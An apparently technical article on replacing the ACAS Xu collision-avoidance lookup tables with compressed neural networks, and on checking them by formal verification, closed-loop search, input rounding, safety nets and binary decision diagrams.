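| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and left or right turns at 1.5° (weak) or 3° (strong) per second. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table that stores a score for each advisory at each of 120 million grid points. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB. Older aircraft computers need a version below about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

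A measured state seldom falls on a grid point, so the system looks up the nearest one and picks the advisory with the best score there. As the state moves from one grid point to the next, the advisory can therefore change only at the halfway mark.

The scores matter as well as the choice. Because sensors are imperfect, the system averages the scores over several possible states before it chooses. With several intruders, it looks up the scores for each one and combines them.

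### Why 45 small networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which needs only 2.4 MB. In many states the two best scores are close together, so a small error can change the advisory. They therefore used an asymmetric loss that penalised errors more heavily if they made the best advisory look worse or another one look better. The network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turn advisories with ordinary squared error and 90–94% with the asymmetric loss. Its advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of all grid points.

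The network took 50 times as long as a table lookup. With up to 30 intruders, the system may need hundreds of evaluations within a second. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations of nine τ values and five previous advisories. Each network has about 11,000 parameters, and only one runs for a given state. The running time fell to 0.97 times that of the table.

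They then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise.

| System | Near mid-air collisions | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| 45 networks, final version | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first version of the networks had 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a sudden drop in the "clear of conflict" score along a narrow band of states, which the networks spread into nearby states. Removing the drop from the training data and adding it back with a formula cut the number of near collisions to 1,564. Training on advisories that included the system's later adjustments to the scores brought it down to 1,451.

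Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks perform as well as the table, and the simulations support this. The simulations do not show that the networks are safer, because the difference is 21 near collisions and chance alone could produce a difference of about 50. The result is also an average over random encounters, so it gives little weight to rare ones.

### Rules for the networks

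Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks in 2017 and tested them with their exact solver, Reluplex. Let s_a(x) be the score of advisory a in state x. In the networks they tested, the lowest score is the best. Three of the rules are:

- **Rule 3.** If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, never advise "clear of conflict" (COC). For all x in X₃: s_COC(x) > min over the four turns of s_a(x).
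- **Rule 8.** If the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left" (WL), advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left". For all x in X₈: min(s_COC(x), s_WL(x)) < min over the other three of s_a(x).
- **Rule 9.** If an intruder is near, advise "strong left" (SL) even though the previous advisory was "weak right". For all x in X₉: s_SL(x) < s_a(x) for every other a.

Each region X is a box. The box for rule 9 covers distances from 2,000 to 7,000 feet, directions θ from −0.4 to −0.14 radians, and intruder headings almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's own (ψ within 0.01 radians of −π). The aircraft's speed is between 100 and 150 feet per second, and the intruder's is between 0 and 150.

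Not every rule applied to every network, which left 171 combinations to check. Reluplex proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Rule 3 held in all 42 networks tested. Rules 8 and 9 each applied to a single network. Reluplex refuted rule 8 and took almost 28 hours to prove rule 9.

The other 35 refutations all concerned rule 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score of the five advisories when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

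The proofs cover every input in a rule's box, including those between grid points. However, Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so it could not rule out that rounding had affected a result, even though it regularly checked the accumulated error.

### Agreement at the table's own points

In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (April 2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with ACAS Xu tables. They separated the grid points where the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" from those where it is a turn.

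| Network | Agreement where the table has "clear of conflict" | Agreement where the table has a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

A single agreement rate would hide this difference. If a share w of the points has "clear of conflict", the overall agreement of the first network is

0.9776w + 0.5744(1 − w)

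Suppose w is 0.95. The overall agreement is then 95.7%, which looks good, but among 1,000 points the network would be wrong at about 21 of the 950 that need no turn and about 21 of the 50 that do. Half of its errors would therefore fall in 5% of the states.

A useless surrogate that always returned "clear of conflict" would score 95.0%. If more than 96.2% of the points had that advisory, it would outscore the network. Testers should therefore report agreement separately for each advisory.

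The figures may overstate the networks' errors, because the networks may have been trained on a different version of the table, in which case part of the disagreement comes from changes to the table. The tables in this comparison have nearly 90 million points for each previous advisory, while the 2018 table had 120 million in total. They also have ten values of τ, while the networks use nine. A difference in versions might also help explain why the rates for turns are so much lower than the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their single large network. A disagreement is also not necessarily dangerous, since the network may only be advising a weak left turn where the table advises a strong one.

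These errors occur at grid points, where the reference values are known, so they are distinct from errors between samples, such as those in the conversion curve. Running the network at every grid point finds all the errors there.

### Encounters that end in a near collision

A rule about one advisory cannot establish that two aircraft stay apart, because that depends on a whole sequence of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, therefore analysed the closed loop of networks and aircraft. They searched backwards from near collisions, which they defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation:

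1. Divide all such states into small sets by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under the advisory then in force.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them and keep only the states where the networks return that advisory.
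4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active.

A search that reaches that distance has found a complete path to a near collision for networks with rounded inputs. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter using the original networks without rounding.

The assumptions favoured the system. Sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew straight. Even so, when the original networks were used, the search usually found a near collision in less than a minute.

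In one encounter, the aircraft was slow and the intruder fast. The networks advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but by then it was too late. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the advisories turned it back. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the angle θ jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider that jump a likely cause. Using the sine and cosine of θ as inputs would remove the jump.

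Random simulation was much worse than the backward search at finding near collisions. With changing vertical separation, batches of 1.5 million random encounters contained an average of 0.07 near collisions, so most batches would have contained none. In 150 million such encounters, no near collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

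For aircraft speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved that no near collision can occur at the one-second checks. The proof took 32 minutes and applies to the networks with rounded inputs, not to the original ones.

The unsafe encounters show that good simulation averages and a set of proven rules are not enough to make a closed loop safe. They involve an early prototype, so they are not evidence about the certified system. They also do not show how much the compression is to blame, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table on the same encounters, and it might also fail in some of them.

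### Rounding the inputs

The simplest repair is to round every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network:

g_rounded(x) = g(q(x))

where q(x) is the grid point nearest to x. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a tester can run them all. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, did this for a grid of 860,672 states. It took 0.38 seconds for a small network and 0.87 seconds for a larger one, on a single processor core. At the rate of the small network, 120 million points would take less than a minute.

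The region of rule 9 contains only 60 grid states, which took 0.002 seconds to check. ReluVal, a program that analyses the network's internal calculations, needed 0.6 seconds for the small network and 171 seconds for the larger one. Checking every grid state also avoids the rounding problem in Reluplex, provided the tester runs the same code that will run in the aircraft. The check also has to include any grid point just outside a rule's region that an input inside the region can round to.

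Rounding adds about 2% to the running time. It also removes the network's smooth transition between grid points, which Julian and colleagues believe helped it avoid some near collisions. Rounding does not correct the network's errors at the grid points. The small network disagreed with its table at 3.13% of grid points, or about 27,000 states, and each error now applies to every input that rounds to that state.

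Jia and Rinard could not obtain the original ACAS Xu table, so they trained their own networks on a modified open-source version. In describing their results, they also give the required advisory for rule 9 as "weak right", although the rule requires "strong left". The study is therefore better evidence of the method's speed than of any particular network's safety.

### Keeping table entries where the network is wrong

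A safety net corrects the errors that remain after rounding. The builder runs the network at every grid point and stores the table's advisory wherever the network disagrees with it. In use, the program rounds the input, checks the stored exceptions and runs the network only if there is no match. The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, but a worse network needs more exceptions.

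In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built two such systems from simplified open-source tables. HCAS advises horizontal turns, with both aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 feet per second, and VCAS advises climbs and descents.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
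| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more that the full ACAS X system needs, but the simplified tables are much smaller to begin with. The safety nets return only an advisory, and a plain list with a one-byte advisory for each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. The list is smaller than either safety net, needs no network and makes no errors at the grid points. A more compact format for the exceptions would reduce the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the VCAS list to 17 MiB.

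The guarantee applies only to grid points, so the system relies on rounding any input between them to the nearest one. Rounding reproduces the original system's advisories if the original also uses the nearest point, as Julian and colleagues report. Christensen and colleagues state instead that the original interpolates the scores between grid points, in which case rounding would change some advisories.

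An earlier type of safety net avoids this dependence by using a verifier to check whole boxes of inputs and storing table entries for every box it cannot verify. Christensen and colleagues report that, to make this feasible, the builders had to fix τ at zero and each of the two speeds at a single value, and they still had to check 304,000 boxes.

### Exact compression with decision diagrams

A table of advisories is repetitive because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. Boniol and colleagues used this repetition to compress the ACAS Xu tables without a network. They wrote each grid point as 30 binary digits and built a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions about those digits that ends in an advisory. Where two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the continuation once.

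The order of the questions has a large effect on the size. For one table, a better order reduced the number of questions from 902,180 to 483,638. Boniol and colleagues also numbered the grid so that neighbouring values differ in only one digit, which allows more branches to be merged.

Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for its table, and all five together take about 12 MB. Boniol and colleagues checked the finished program against every table entry and found no difference. Lookups took an average of 3 to 7 microseconds on four small onboard computers, compared with 72 to 514 for the networks.

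Checking a rule is simple with a diagram. The program looks for states where the rule applies and the advisory breaks it, and the rule holds exactly when there are none. A rule can also relate two inputs, such as "the intruder is slower than the aircraft". Many network verifiers cannot express such a rule because they work on boxes, which give each input its own fixed range.

These checks showed that the tables break some of the 2017 rules. Rule 7 forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large, but the tables for a previous "weak left" or "weak right" contain such turns. Rule 5 requires "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, and two tables break it. Katz and colleagues had tested each of these rules on only one network. A network that reproduced the tables perfectly would break both rules if tested for every previous advisory, so someone first has to decide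 whether the tables or the rules take precedence.

The main drawback of the diagrams is that they hold no scores. They can handle only one intruder at a time and do not allow the averaging over uncertain states that the original system uses. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams substantially larger.

### When to use no network

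For a single intruder and a well-measured state, a network has little advantage. Each choice among the five advisories takes three bits, so the 120 million choices in the 2018 table would take 45 MB as a plain list, which is below the 120 MB limit for older hardware. A decision diagram is smaller still. In general, a builder should not use a neural surrogate if the reference is a finite table, users need only its choices, and an exact copy fits in memory and runs fast enough.

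The case for a network is stronger when the system needs scores. Even at two bytes each, the 600 million scores would take 1.2 GB, while the 45 networks approximate them in about 2 MB. A safety net that stores only advisories does not correct errors here, because the system combines the scores for all the intruders before choosing an advisory. The surrogate can rank the advisories correctly for each intruder and still produce the wrong choice when the scores are combined. A builder who needs to combine scores has to bound their errors or test the combined choice.
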